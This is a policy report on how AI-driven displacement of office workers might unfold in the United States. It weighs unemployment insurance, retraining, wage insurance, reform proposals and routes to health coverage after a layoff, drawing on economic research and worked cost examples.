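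The panel seems to have been too cautious about what AI can do, at least in the short term. Its median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. In early May, before the Forecasting Research Institute had closed the survey, METR reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3.1 hours. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which covers an earlier survey of the panel, also found large disagreements among the experts, so the median is not a consensus.

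The AI Futures Project, by contrast, overestimated the speed of AI progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress had been about 65% as fast as their earlier scenario predicted, and later raised this figure to about 75%. Recent evidence makes a date well before 2050 more likely than the panel thought, but a forecast of 2027 allows little time for unexpected obstacles.

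### How quickly employers would use it

Even if AI could do all office work in 2028, most office workers might still have jobs that year. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly but think people and organisations will limit how fast it changes society. For example, AI may help researchers find new drugs sooner, but clinical trials still take years because of regulations and safety risks. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which also changed the economy profoundly.

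Kapoor and colleagues doubt that AI's success at tasks a computer can easily check will carry over to open-ended work. When they had AI agents do open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. The researchers give no date for when AI will match people, so their view does not directly contradict the other forecasts.

Firms have so far adopted AI much faster than it has changed their workforces. Orrell (2026), in *THE DAILY SCRAPE*, summarises an international survey of executives in which 78% of firms used AI but reported almost no net effect on employment over the previous three years. The executives estimated that AI had added 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth and expected it to add 0.6 points a year over the next three. They may not know exactly what AI contributed, so these are rough estimates, but they are consistent with unemployment of only 4.0%.

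If AI becomes much more capable, it may replace workers faster than it has in the past few years. A firm that automates a department today has to reorganise its work around a system that still makes mistakes. A more capable AI could plan the reorganisation, rewrite the firm's software and use the same documents as the employees it replaced. New companies could start with hardly any staff and undercut older ones. Regulators, long contracts and customers' distrust would still slow the change, but a firm losing business to a cheaper rival could not put off automating for decades.

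How fast employers adopt AI could determine how many workers are displaced. If employers automated 10% of the remaining office jobs each year, about a third would be left after ten years, and many of the cuts could come through retirements and ordinary departures. If they automated 30% a year, only about a third would be left after three years. Far more people would lose their jobs at once, and they would have little time to train for other work.

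Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that people who predicted AI's capabilities well have been worse at predicting politics and the economy. The forecasts for 2027 and 2028 are therefore more useful as warnings of what AI may be able to do than as dates for mass unemployment.

### Whether to keep people in work that pays little

If wages collapsed, many people might still want a job for companionship, routine or a sense of purpose. Korinek and Juelfs examine whether society should keep people in work for these reasons. In their model, work is worthwhile if its pay and enjoyment together are worth more than the free time it takes.

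Suppose someone values an hour of free time at $15 and the enjoyment of an hour's work at $5. The job is worth doing for $12 an hour but not for $8. If the same person valued the enjoyment at $20, they would have reason to keep working even if the work produced nothing anyone would buy. People with more income from other sources need higher pay to give up their free time, because an extra dollar matters less to them.

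Korinek and Juelfs conclude that, as machines produce more, society should phase out work first for people who produce little and do not enjoy their jobs. Many welfare systems do the reverse by requiring people with low earning power to work. Korinek and Juelfs cite a Gallup survey in which about 65% of US employees were not engaged at work, and suggest that these employees would give up work in exchange for less than their current pay. That may not follow, since someone who finds the work dull may still value seeing colleagues every day.

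They see a case for subsidising work when it benefits other people or when workers underestimate what it does for them. The benefits to others include friendships at work and political stability. A lonely person, for example, might turn down a job without realising how much a regular schedule would help.

Suppose a job pays $8 an hour and a person expects $4 worth of enjoyment from each hour. If free time is worth $15 an hour to them, they will turn the job down. But if each hour also brings $2 of benefits that the person overlooks and $3 of benefits to other people, the job is worth $17 an hour in total. A subsidy of $5 an hour would persuade the person to take it. The same reasoning supports a tax on work that does harm, for example by adding to traffic or encouraging people to compete for status.

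It is hard to know how large such a subsidy should be. Korinek and Juelfs cite a review of research which found that losing a job can harm people's health, families and children's education. Retirement, however, makes people happier on average. Korinek and Juelfs infer that the harm depends partly on how society treats people without work. Retired people are widely seen as having earned their rest, and customs and institutions support them.

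Retirement is an imperfect comparison, though. Most retired people have a pension, expected to stop working, and have friends their age who have also stopped. A 25-year-old who has never found a job may have none of these. The comparison gives some reason to think people could live well without jobs, but it doesn't show that they would adjust easily.

In the long run, Korinek and Juelfs favour giving people an income whether or not they work, and developing other sources of friendship, structure and purpose. They accept that this could take a generation and that governments may need to support jobs in the meantime for people who want them. A subsidised job can still provide colleagues and a timetable, but people may find less purpose in it if they know a machine could do it better.

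## What displaced workers lose, and how much unemployment support replaces

American workers who lose a long-held job in a mass layoff often earn less for the next 20 years, and their risk of dying rises. Unemployment insurance pays some of their bills for a few months but replaces only a small part of their long-term losses. It works best for people who soon find a similar job. It is therefore a reasonable response to limited displacement, but it would do little for workers in a mass displacement and would hardly help at all if most paid work ended.

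### Lost earnings

The cost of a layoff is hard to measure because nobody knows what the person would have earned otherwise. Firms may also dismiss their least productive employees first, and those employees might have fallen behind anyway. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1992) avoided much of this problem by studying Pennsylvania firms that had cut more than 30% of their workforce, where most people lose their jobs for reasons that have little to do with their performance. The workers had been with the same employer since at least 1974 and left between 1980 and 1986. The study compared their official earnings records with those of similar workers who kept their jobs.

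Six years after the layoff, the displaced workers earned 25% less than expected, and the gap had stopped closing after the third year. Their earnings had started to slip about three years before the layoff, so a study that used earnings from only one year before it as the baseline would have found a loss about half as large.

Displaced manufacturing workers who found new jobs in manufacturing still earned 20% less than expected, compared with 38% less for those who left the sector. Part of a long-serving worker's pay therefore seems to depend on the particular employer, perhaps because some of the worker's skills are not needed at other firms, though the study could not identify the reason. If AI took over an occupation in every industry at once, more people would be in the position of the workers who had to leave manufacturing.

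Office workers may lose less than these averages suggest. Five years after a layoff, people from finance and services earned about $2,530 a year less than expected, at 1980s prices, while metalworkers earned $11,200 less. Western Pennsylvania was also in a deep slump at the time, but Jacobson and colleagues estimate that the average loss would have been only 30% smaller if the whole state had done as well as Philadelphia.

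In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011), Davis and von Wachter used Social Security records from 1974 to 2008 to study men aged 50 or under who had worked for at least three years at a firm that then cut 30% or more of its staff. Men who lost their jobs while the economy was growing earned 25% less than comparable men in the first year and about 10% less 10 to 20 years later. Men who lost their jobs in a recession earned 39% less in the first year and 15% to 20% less in the long run.

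They also added up the losses over 20 years, discounting later years at 5% a year, so that a dollar lost ten years after the job loss counts as 61 cents. The total came to 1.4 years of former pay for men who lost their jobs when national unemployment was below 6%, and 2.8 years when it was above 8%. For someone who had earned $60,000 a year, that is $84,000 at the lower unemployment rate and $168,000 at the higher one.

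With unemployment at 4.0% in November 2026, the losses of people who lose their jobs to AI now are probably closer to the smaller figure. Mass displacement would increase the loss from each layoff, because many more people would be competing for the same vacancies. Even the larger figure might then be too low, since it is based on recessions that ended.

These estimates of the loss may be somewhat too high, because the men in the comparison group all kept their jobs for at least two more years and so may have been luckier or more capable than average. However, the results changed little when researchers chose the comparison group differently.

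More recent layoffs have had similar effects. Five years after losing their jobs in the Great Recession of 2007–2009, workers in Washington State earned 16% less than people with stable jobs. *The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss across Countries* (Bertheau, Acabbi and colleagues, 2023) used the same method to compare seven European countries. Earnings losses were smallest in Denmark and Sweden and about three times as large in Italy, Spain and Portugal, mainly because fewer people there found another job.

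All this research covers people who had held a job for years. Davis and von Wachter point out that many layoffs, perhaps most, do little financial harm because the workers soon find another job as good. The research also leaves out people employers never hired, although the best evidence so far that AI affects employment concerns young people looking for office jobs.

### Deaths after a layoff

*Job Displacement and Mortality* (Sullivan and von Wachter, 2009) matched the earnings records of male workers in Pennsylvania with U.S. death records from 1980 to 2006. Men who lost their jobs in a mass layoff after many years with their employer were 50% to 100% more likely to die in the following year than expected. The difference shrank quickly, but after 20 years their annual risk of death was still 10% to 15% higher. If that increase persisted, a man who lost his job at 40 would live 1 to 1.5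 years less.

Few men of that age die in any year, so the first-year increase adds few deaths. If four in every 1,000 would normally have died, a rise of 50% to 100% means two to four more deaths per 1,000. The smaller increase in later years lowers life expectancy more because it continues into ages when death is more common.

Sullivan and von Wachter tested whether the men had been less healthy to begin with or had worked in more dangerous industries, and found that neither accounted for the results. Mortality rose more among men who lost more of their earnings, which suggests that money was part of the reason. Many would also have lost their employer's health plan. If lost income causes some of the deaths, better unemployment support could prevent some of them, but the study did not test this. It covered only men in one state during a severe industrial decline, so the effect on today's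 office workers could be quite different.

### Who gets unemployment insurance

Each US state runs its own unemployment insurance programme within federal rules. According to Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, applicants must have lost their job through no fault of their own, be looking for work, and have earned enough, generally over about 12 months. Many part-time workers earn too little to qualify, and state programmes also exclude people looking for their first job and most freelancers and gig workers.

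Almost 75% of unemployed people who might have been eligible for benefits had not applied for them, according to a 2022 Bureau of Labor Statistics finding cited by Equitable Growth, a think tank that supports expanding unemployment benefits. Some would probably have been turned down, but others misunderstood the rules or gave up on a complicated application. In most of the recent years outside the pandemic, fewer than a third of unemployed Americans received regular state benefits.

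Most states aim to replace about half of a worker's former pay, up to a weekly maximum, so well-paid workers get a much smaller share. The amounts vary widely, and Equitable Growth reports that Florida and Arizona replace less than 15% of average weekly wages. Most states pay benefits for up to 26 weeks, but Florida, Kentucky and North Carolina pay for only up to 12, and Massachusetts pays for up to 30.

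A federal-state programme called Extended Benefits can add 13 to 20 weeks of benefits in states where unemployment is high. It has rarely helped much because its conditions are too strict, so Congress has had to pass temporary extensions in nine downturns or crises. Even with these extensions, many people in the recessions of 2001 and 2007–2009 ran out of benefits before they found work, and their income and spending fell sharply.

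AI could displace many people without triggering Extended Benefits. The programme depends on measures of unemployment, which can stay low if displaced workers stop looking for jobs or if employers mainly hire fewer beginners.

States fund regular benefits mostly with a payroll tax on employers, which often applies to only a small part of each salary. The federal unemployment tax applies to the first $7,000 of a worker's annual pay, and some states use the same limit. In a state that charges 3% on $7,000, an employer pays $210 a year for each worker. A laid-off worker who receives $500 a week for 26 weeks gets $13,000, about what the employer would pay in tax for that worker over 62 years. The fund breaks even if about one worker in 62 claims the full amount each year.

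States charge employers a higher unemployment tax rate if they have laid off many people, which should make a firm slightly less likely to replace its staff with AI. But the firm pays that rate only on the workers who remain. A new company that uses AI to do the same work with hardly any employees pays almost nothing into the unemployment fund, even if it has driven older competitors out of business.

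When a fund runs out, the state can borrow from the federal government but must repay the money. After the 2007–2009 recession, many states responded by cutting benefits.

### An office worker's income over 18 months

Suppose an office worker earning $78,000 a year, or $1,500 a week, loses the job to AI. The worker searches for a year, then takes a job at $1,200 a week, 20% less. This is not unusual in a bad job market. Davis and von Wachter cite a government survey of people who lost a job between 2007 and 2009 after holding it for at least three years. In January 2010, only 49% of them were working, and 36% of those with jobs earned at least 20% less than before.

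The worker would have earned $117,000 in 18 months at the old job. The table compares that with the worker's actual income before tax under three levels of unemployment benefit. It excludes savings, severance pay and any income from a partner.

| Unemployment benefit | Total benefit | Pay from the new job | Income over 18 months | Share of former pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $275 a week for 12 weeks | $3,300 | $31,200 | $34,500 | 29% |
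| $500 a week for 26 weeks | $13,000 | $31,200 | $44,200 | 38% |
| $750 a week for 30 weeks | $22,500 | $31,200 | $53,700 | 46% |

In the middle case, the worker gets a third of their former pay for six months and then nothing for another six. Rent and loan payments are still due, so the months without income could do more damage than one would expect from the 18-month total.

Finding work sooner raises the worker's income more than a higher benefit does. If the worker found the same job after six months, income in the middle case would rise by $31,200, to $75,400. Moving from the lowest benefit in the table to the highest adds $19,200. A larger benefit could still be worth more than it costs if it lets people wait for a job that suits them. Research cited by Equitable Growth found that when North Carolina cut the amount and duration of its benefits in 2013, people there ended up in worse-matched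 jobs at lower wages.

The benefits replace an even smaller share of the long-run loss. If this worker loses 1.4 years of pay, as Davis and von Wachter's average for times of low unemployment suggests, the loss is about $109,000, and the $13,000 in benefits covers 12% of it. If the worker loses 2.8 years of pay, the benefits cover 6%.

### The pandemic expansion

In March 2020, the United States suddenly had to support many more unemployed people. States normally received a little over 200,000 new claims a week, but at the peak they received about six million. Congress added $600 a week to every benefit until the end of July, and later $300 a week until September 2021. It also let people claim for much longer and created a programme for freelancers and gig workers.

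A $600 weekly supplement on top of a $500 benefit would have given the office worker in the example 73% of former pay. Someone who had earned $600 a week and qualified for a $300 benefit would have received 150%. Congress chose a flat amount partly because many states' computer systems could not calculate a different supplement for each person.

*Spending and Job-Finding Impacts of Expanded Unemployment Benefits* (Ganong, Greig and colleagues, 2024) used bank records to show that supplements to unemployment benefits raised spending a lot but slowed the return to work only slightly. The effect on job searches might be larger when employers are hiring normally, although Equitable Growth cites research on California from 2000 to 2020 that also found little harm.

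Benefits during the expansion came to roughly $900 billion. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, estimated that $100 billion to $135 billion of that was lost to fraud. Many people waited weeks for their first payment. Younger, less-educated and non-White workers were less likely to report receiving benefits, according to Equitable Growth.

The United States can therefore support tens of millions of unemployed people for more than a year if Congress agrees to pay for it. In 2020, almost everyone could see the emergency and expected it to end. Most of the early layoffs were temporary, and many people went back to their old employer. The programmes expired in 2021, and an effort to expand the system permanently failed. AI could displace as many workers over several years, without a sudden emergency that pushes Congress to act, and those workers would have no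 old job to return to.

### Retraining

Retraining could help displaced workers for much longer than a few months of benefits would, but large public programmes have a poor record. In a federal trial that began in 2011, job centres in 28 areas chose at random which jobseekers could get money for a course. After 30 months, the jobseekers who could get this money were earning no more than those offered only other help. The difference may have been small because many people without the funding found training elsewhere.

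The United States also funded courses through Trade Adjustment Assistance, a programme for people who lost their jobs to foreign competition. *Adjusting to Automation*, an essay from Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management, reports that only 37% of the people the programme trained found work in the occupation they had trained for. The essay attributes this partly to a budget of about $2,000 per person, which was too little for a long course, and to training that did not match the vacancies.

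Programmes that train people for specific employers or industries have done better. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2022) reviewed randomised trials of several such programmes and found that they raised earnings by 12% to 34%. The programmes helped mostly low-wage workers find better jobs in fields such as IT and health care, and they selected applicants who seemed likely to finish. It is unclear whether they would work as well for a 50-year-old accountant who already earns more than most of these jobs pay.

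In *Government Won't Help AI Job Transition*, former senator Phil Gramm and Michael Solon argue that past programmes did little for displaced workers, cost society a lot and could leave millions idle if the government expanded them. The federal trial supports the first claim for ordinary retraining, but the industry programmes are a clear exception. The evidence on unemployment benefits gives little reason to expect that they would lead millions to stop working.

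AI may also become able to do a job while workers are still retraining for it. Someone who began a two-year programming course in 2022 would have finished in 2024, when employers were hiring fewer young software developers. Short courses reduce this risk but teach less.

### Wage insurance

Most of the long-run loss comes after people have found another job, when unemployment benefits have stopped. If the new job pays less than the old one, wage insurance covers part of the difference. Brookings' *Wage insurance* (2016) gives the example of a worker who used to earn $800 a week and now earns $400. A programme that covers half of the loss, up to $200 a week, would raise this worker's income to $600 for as long as the payments last.

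The payment also gives people more reason to accept a job quickly. An unemployed person who receives $300 a week gains only $100 by taking a $400 job, but gains $300 if the job comes with a $200 top-up. People might accept a bad job too soon, though, and employers might offer lower wages if they know the government will make up half the difference.

Trade Adjustment Assistance included a small wage insurance scheme, generally for people aged 50 or over. In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, the research behind Marketplace's *The case for wage insurance to offset future job disruption* (2024), Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared people just old enough to qualify with people slightly too young. Those who qualified went back to work sooner, which was the main reason they earned more in total over the following years. The economists estimate that the scheme paid for itself,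 since people who work pay taxes and claim fewer benefits.

A Canadian trial in the 1990s, the Earnings Supplement Project, had less encouraging results. It offered randomly selected laid-off workers 75% of their lost earnings for up to two years if they took a full-time job within about six months. The offer had only a small effect on how many people worked. A randomized trial is usually more reliable than a comparison around an age limit, but this one covered workers of all ages in a different labour market. Wage insurance may work best for older workers, who often face the largest pay cuts.

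### Proposals from 2026

In *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, Robert Litan, an economist who has promoted wage insurance for decades, proposes a version for AI and argues that the country can afford it. One of his earlier plans gives an idea of the cost. In *Insuring America's Workers in a New Era of Offshoring*, Brainard, Warren and Litan (2005) proposed covering half of a displaced worker's loss, up to $10,000 a year for two years. They estimated the cost at about $3.5 billion a year, roughly $25 for each employed American at the time.

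That price was based on 2005 levels of displacement. If AI displaced 8.4 million people (one in ten of the workers who now hold an employer health plan) and all of them took jobs that entitled them to the maximum, the payments would cost $84 billion a year. The government could still afford this, but it would have to collect much more than $25 per worker.

In *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, the political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez (2026) proposes letting people who lose their jobs choose between the state programme and a fund run by a union or another workers' organisation. The fund would pay their benefits, arrange retraining and help them find work. Employer and worker contributions and federal subsidies would pay for it, and the state would transfer enough money to cover the benefits of anyone who chose a union fund.

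The direct cost would depend mainly on how generous the benefits and subsidies were, since the union funds would partly replace payments that states already make. Hertel-Fernandez also wants the funds to recruit members for unions, which now represent about one worker in ten, down from a third in the 1950s. Before any jobs are lost, stronger unions might win workers a say in how their employers use AI. Many employers and Republican politicians would probably oppose the plan because it could strengthen unions. In a poll by the Center for Shared AI Prosperity, which published the proposal, at least half of voters supported it after hearing arguments for and against.

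Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argues that uncertainty about how many jobs AI will eliminate does not justify waiting to act. It recommends that unemployment insurance pay more, last longer and cover more people, but argues that even a reformed system could not cope alone with a lasting change in the labour market. Some experts and policymakers have proposed that benefits replace 50% or 75% of lost wages nationwide.

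A rough calculation shows what such an increase could cost. If a million people who earned $1,500 a week each claimed $500 a week for 26 weeks, the benefits would cost $13 billion. Paying them 75% of their former wages for a full year would cost $58.5 billion. The same benefits for 8.4 million people would cost $491 billion, more than half of what the country spent on unemployment benefits during the pandemic.

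Third Way's *AI Disruption Plan* calls for a guaranteed national minimum benefit, federal wage insurance for older workers and support that expands automatically when layoffs rise. The expansion wouldn't have to wait for Congress to act, but because it depends on layoffs, it would miss a slump in hiring. According to The New York Times' *The Federal Safety Net Isn’t Ready for Artificial Intelligence*, Senator Ron Wyden is working on a bill to give extra income support to people who lose their jobs to AI and are retraining.

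A programme that supports only people displaced by AI has to decide who qualifies. Economists with millions of payroll records disagree about how much AI has contributed to the fall in hiring, and a caseworker would have far less evidence. Employers can also have reasons to exaggerate or hide AI's role. Two people laid off from the same office could get different support because one manager cited AI and the other cited weak sales. Raising benefits for everyone who loses a job avoids this problem but costs more.

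### Denmark

Denmark already has funds similar to those Hertel-Fernandez proposes. Workers can join an unemployment insurance fund, often linked to a union, and pay a monthly fee, while the government covers most of the remaining cost. Members who lose their jobs can get up to 90% of their former pay for up to two years. People who have not joined a fund must rely on a lower, means-tested benefit.

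Benefits are capped at roughly $3,000 a month, so well-paid workers get much less than 90%. The office worker in the example would get a little under half of their former pay, which is more than the $500 a week in the middle case but less than the highest benefit in the table. The main advantage is that the payments would not stop after six months. The worker would get about $36,000 over a year without a job, instead of $13,000, and could keep claiming if the search took longer.

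Denmark also spends heavily on training and help with job searches, and its employers can lay people off fairly easily. Danish workers lose less from a layoff than workers in most of the other countries that Bertheau and colleagues studied, mainly because they find new jobs. The benefits may contribute to that, but so may the training, low unemployment or the structure of Danish industry. If AI greatly reduced the number of vacancies, Denmark could pay benefits for longer than most American states do, but its workers would lose much of their advantage because fewer of them would find new jobs.

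### If there is no comparable next job

Retraining and wage insurance help only workers who find a new job. If AI can do nearly all office work, displaced accountants could train as carers or electricians, but so many others would do the same that pay in those jobs would fall. Courses would still help people who enrolled early, but they would not increase the number of well-paid jobs.

Wage insurance pays nothing to someone who cannot find work, and little to someone whose pay falls sharply. Suppose an accountant used to earn $50 an hour and can now earn only $5, because AI can do the job at that price. Insurance that covers half of the loss would pay $22.50 an hour, but a limit of $10,000 a year reduces this to $5 an hour over 2,000 hours of work. That brings the accountant's pay to $10 an hour for two years, after which it returns to $5. Without the limit, the government would pay $45,000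 a year to each such worker.

Unemployment insurance would at least pay people who have no job, but only for a while. It would also run out of money. If one worker in ten claimed $13,000 in a year, the state fund that collects $210 per worker would need about six times its normal income, and it would also lose contributions from people who no longer had jobs. A union-run fund that relied on the same tax would have the same problem. The requirement to look for work would make little sense, because it would mostly punish people for not applying for jobs that no one could get.

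*Resilient by Design* accounts for this case by proposing two levels of support. If AI raises unemployment only briefly, displaced workers would get longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance. If large numbers of people stay out of work, the government would guarantee them an income and put less emphasis on getting them into jobs. A policy framework that the AI company Anthropic published in June 2026 also proposes stronger measures as disruption increases. Its stated aim is to give workers, firms and governments time to adapt.

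It is hard to know when to switch, because a recession can also leave many people without work for a year or two. A government that concluded too early that the jobs were gone might stop helping people who could still have found one. If it waited too long, people would use up their benefits and savings before the switch. One warning sign would be a growing number of people running out of benefits while the economy expands but vacancies do not recover.

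Time to adapt also helps some people more than others. Two more years of benefits could support a 60-year-old accountant until 62, the earliest age for claiming a Social Security pension. A 30-year-old accountant with no prospect of a decent wage would still be 30 years from that age when the benefits ended, and would need a permanent source of income.

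## How Americans lose and regain health coverage when a job ends

Unemployment benefits replace some of a laid-off worker's pay, but not the health plan that came with the job. Most Americans have other ways to get insurance, and since the main parts of the Affordable Care Act (ACA) took effect in 2014, fewer people have become uninsured after losing a job. But some of these alternatives have become more expensive or harder to get since the end of 2025. The research on coverage after job loss also comes from periods when layoffs were limited and many people soon found another job. In a mass displacement, many more people could lose their coverage, and hospitals would lose some of their best-paying patients.

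### One family's options after a layoff

Suppose the office worker from the earlier example, who earned $78,000 a year, loses the job at the end of June. The worker gets $500 a week in unemployment benefits, or about $2,167 a month, for 26 weeks. The worker's employer plan also covers a partner, who has no job, and their two children. If the plan costs the 2026 average of $28,303 a year, the worker has been paying about $623 a month and the employer the rest. Coverage usually ends on the last day of work or at the end of that month.

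COBRA would let the family keep the same plan for up to 18 months. *Unemployment, Health Insurance, and the COVID-19 Recession* (2020) explains that the worker would have to pay the employer's share too, plus a 2% administration fee. The total would be $2,406 a month, $239 more than the unemployment benefit. Levin-Scherz (2026) reports in *Employer-sponsored health insurance family premiums now average over $28,000* that the average premium for a single person in 2026 is $9,804 a year. With the 2% fee, COBRA would cost a single person about $833 a month.

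Prices will probably rise in 2027. Employers surveyed by the consulting firm Marsh expect to spend 8.2% more per employee on health benefits, according to *Uninsured Rate for Working-Age U.S. Adults Rises to 11.2%* (2026). The labour economist Kathryn Anne Edwards (2026), in *Universal public health insurance is the answer*, puts the expected increase in employer premiums at 11%. Increases of this size would raise the family's COBRA cost to about $2,600 to $2,670 a month.

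Few unemployed people use COBRA. Nishiyama (2026), in *The Impact of Job Displacement on Health Insurance Status*, cites an estimate that about 130,000 of 11.5 million unemployed adults under 65 had it in 2017. The federal rules do not apply to the smallest employers, and COBRA is not available if the employer closes and its health plan ends. It can still be worth the price for someone undergoing expensive treatment whose doctors do not accept other plans.

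If the worker's partner has a job with family coverage, the family can join that plan within 30 days. This is often the best option because the partner's employer pays most of the premium. It is less reliable if both partners do work that AI can take over.

The family could also buy a plan on the Marketplace, the exchanges the ACA created for individual insurance. They have 60 days to do so after losing coverage, and insurers cannot reject them because of an illness. The government subsidises these plans for households with incomes between one and four times the poverty line. *Will Employers Stop Offering Health Insurance?* (Pope, 2026) puts that range for 2026 at $33,000 to $132,000 for a family of four and $15,960 to $63,840 for a single person.

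The subsidy limits the cost of a benchmark plan to a share of the household's income, up to about 10%. This family's income for the year would be $52,000, with $39,000 from wages and $13,000 from unemployment benefits. A benchmark plan would cost them about $200 a month.

Medicaid would cost the family little or nothing. Under the ACA, 40 states and the District of Columbia have expanded it to adults with incomes up to 138% of the poverty line. Eligibility depends on current monthly income, so wages from before the layoff do not count. The limit for a family of four is about $3,795 a month, so all four could enrol if they lived in one of these states. They could not choose a subsidised Marketplace plan instead, because people who qualify for Medicaid cannot get the subsidy.

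| Route | Time limit | Main condition | Approximate monthly cost for the family |
|---|---|---|---|
| COBRA | 60 days | The employer still has a health plan | $2,406 |
| Partner's employer plan | 30 days | The partner has a job with family coverage | $623 |
| Marketplace plan with subsidy | 60 days | Yearly income of $33,000 to $132,000, and no access to Medicaid or an affordable employer plan | $200 |
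| Medicaid in an expansion state | None | Monthly income of no more than $3,795 | Little or nothing |

A single worker with the same pay and benefits would be worse off. The Medicaid limit for one person is about $1,835 a month, so an unemployment benefit of $2,167 is too high to qualify. The worker could get a Marketplace subsidy, but it would depend on the whole year's income of $52,000. A benchmark plan could therefore cost around $430 a month, about a fifth of the unemployment benefit.

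### When unemployment benefits run out

By the end of December, the worker has used up the 26 weeks of benefits. In an expansion state, a family with no income can stay on Medicaid if the parents meet its new work requirement or are exempt from it.

In the ten states that have not expanded Medicaid, the parents may have no affordable option. Congress set the lower income limit for Marketplace subsidies at the poverty line because it expected Medicaid to cover poorer people everywhere. In 2012, the Supreme Court let states refuse the expansion. Adults in the states that did can be too poor for a subsidy but still not qualify for Medicaid. Medicaid there usually excludes adults without children or a disability and sets a very low income limit for parents. The children would generally still qualify for public insurance.

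Finding a job may not immediately qualify a family for a subsidy. In the earlier example, the worker starts a new job at $1,200 a week after a year without work and earns $31,200 by the end of the second calendar year, less than the $33,000 a family of four needs to qualify. Applicants must estimate their income for the whole year, which is difficult if they do not know when they will find work. If they earn more than they expected, they may have to repay some of the subsidy.

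### How often job loss leaves people uninsured

The ACA has reduced the loss of coverage after a layoff but has not eliminated it. *Job Loss and Health Insurance Coverage* (Schaller and Zerpa, 2026) estimates the effect of losing a job involuntarily, using surveys that follow the same people over time. Before 2014, job loss reduced the share of workers with insurance by about 16 percentage points, and the effect lasted more than a year. Since then, the reduction has been about 10 points, and people have regained coverage faster. Middle-income workers benefited most from the change.

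If ten million workers lost their jobs, a 10-point reduction in coverage would leave about one million of them uninsured, or 1.6 million at the pre-2014 rate. Neither figure includes family members. Workers with an employer plan cover an average of nearly one other person, so the first figure could rise to close to two million if every displaced worker had one dependant who was equally likely to become uninsured. The total would probably be lower, because children can get public insurance at higher family incomes than adults can.

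Other studies disagree about how well the ACA works after a layoff. According to Tradeoffs, a health policy news organisation, Sumit Agarwal and Benjamin Sommers found that job loss raised the uninsured rate by about 5% between 2011 and 2013 but not at all between 2014 and 2016. However, Nishiyama, who studied nearly the same later period, found that the share of displaced workers with insurance from their own employer fell by 18 to 20 percentage points within a few months and hardly recovered over the following year.

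Nishiyama also found that Medicaid enrolment rose by more than 12 percentage points within a year in expansion states but did not change elsewhere. The share of people who bought their own insurance did not rise noticeably at any income level, even though subsidies were available. The sample included only 486 people who had lost a job, so the exact numbers are uncertain. Still, the results suggest that Medicaid helps displaced workers much more than the Marketplace does, and that their coverage depends heavily on the state they live in.

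The 10-point estimate may be too low for mass displacement because it includes people who soon found new jobs. Suppose that seven million of the ten million displaced workers had been on their employer's plan, and that half of them join a new employer's plan, 2.5 million find other insurance and one million become uninsured. If none of the seven million found a new job with insurance, and the same share of those looking for other coverage found it, two million would become uninsured. More people might qualify for Medicaid as their incomes fell, but this would help mainly in states that have expanded Medicaid.

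### Higher Marketplace prices since 2025

The estimates also come from a time when some rules were more generous. From 2021 to 2025, Congress offered larger Marketplace subsidies, with no upper income limit. After these expired, the number of people with individual insurance fell 18%, from 25.2 million in June 2025 to 20.5 million in June 2026, according to KFF's *Individual Market Enrollment Continues to Fall Through Mid-2026* (2026). That was still over seven million more than in June 2019.

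TIME magazine reported that Marketplace premiums rose by an average of 58% in 2026, while Kuttner (2026) writes in *The Road to Universal Medicare* that the average subsidised customer's premium more than doubled. These estimates may differ partly because many people switched to cheaper plans. In a KFF survey of people who had Marketplace coverage in 2025, 22% had moved to another source of insurance and 9% were uninsured.

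The return of the upper income limit can hurt people who lose a well-paid job late in the year. If the single office worker lost the job at the end of September instead of June, the year's income would be $65,000, too high for any subsidy. If this worker is 60 and a benchmark plan costs $14,000 a year at full price, the worker would pay about $6,200 with an income of $62,000. At $65,000, the worker would pay the full $14,000, despite now living on $500 a week.

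Marketplace insurers have proposed a median premium increase of 15% for 2027. On average, they added about four percentage points of that because they expect more people to leave and the remaining customers to be sicker. People who get a subsidy are largely protected because their payments depend on income, but everyone else pays the full increase.

### Medicaid's new work requirement

Medicaid is also becoming harder to keep. Under a 2025 federal law, adults aged 19 to 64 who qualify through the ACA expansion or certain similar state programmes must show that they work or do something comparable. About 20 million people are in this group (Vollers, 2026, *Feds unveil new Medicaid work requirement rules*). States must introduce the requirement by January 1, 2027, and a few already have.

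According to Paluzzi (2026), in *Medicaid Work Requirements Start No Later Than January 1, 2027*, people can meet the Medicaid work requirement by spending 80 hours a month on work, community service or a work programme, by studying at least half-time, or by having an income of at least $580 a month. Paluzzi does not list looking for a job on one's own as a way to meet it.

The income option may protect some people while they receive unemployment benefits, because the rule refers to monthly income rather than wages specifically. When the benefits run out, they might have to find an unpaid activity or a course just as they lose their last regular income. If five million people each had to do 80 hours of community service a month, that would total 400 million hours, about as much as 2.3 million full-time employees work in a month.

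The law exempts people who are pregnant, have recently given birth, or are medically frail, as well as people caring for a disabled person or a child aged 13 or younger. In the example family, both parents could be exempt if one of the children were 12. If the children were 15 and 17, each parent would need another exemption or 80 hours of activity.

States can also excuse people in certain short-term emergencies. One exception covers counties with an unemployment rate of at least 8%, or 1.5 times the national rate if that is lower. With national unemployment at 4.0%, the threshold would be 6%. According to the *State Implementation Playbook* (2026), a guide for people helping former prisoners keep Medicaid, a state must adopt all four emergency exceptions or none. As with Extended Benefits, displaced workers who stopped looking for jobs would not count towards the unemployment rate.

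If a state cannot confirm that someone meets the requirement, the person has 30 days to provide evidence before losing coverage. People who lose Medicaid for this reason cannot get a Marketplace subsidy. Supporters of the requirement argue that adults who can work should do so in return for public help. Oregon's governor, Tina Kotek, warns that paperwork and computer failures could cause eligible people to lose their insurance. If many workers lost their jobs at once, those who did everything they could to find new ones might still lose coverage unless they also volunteered or studied.

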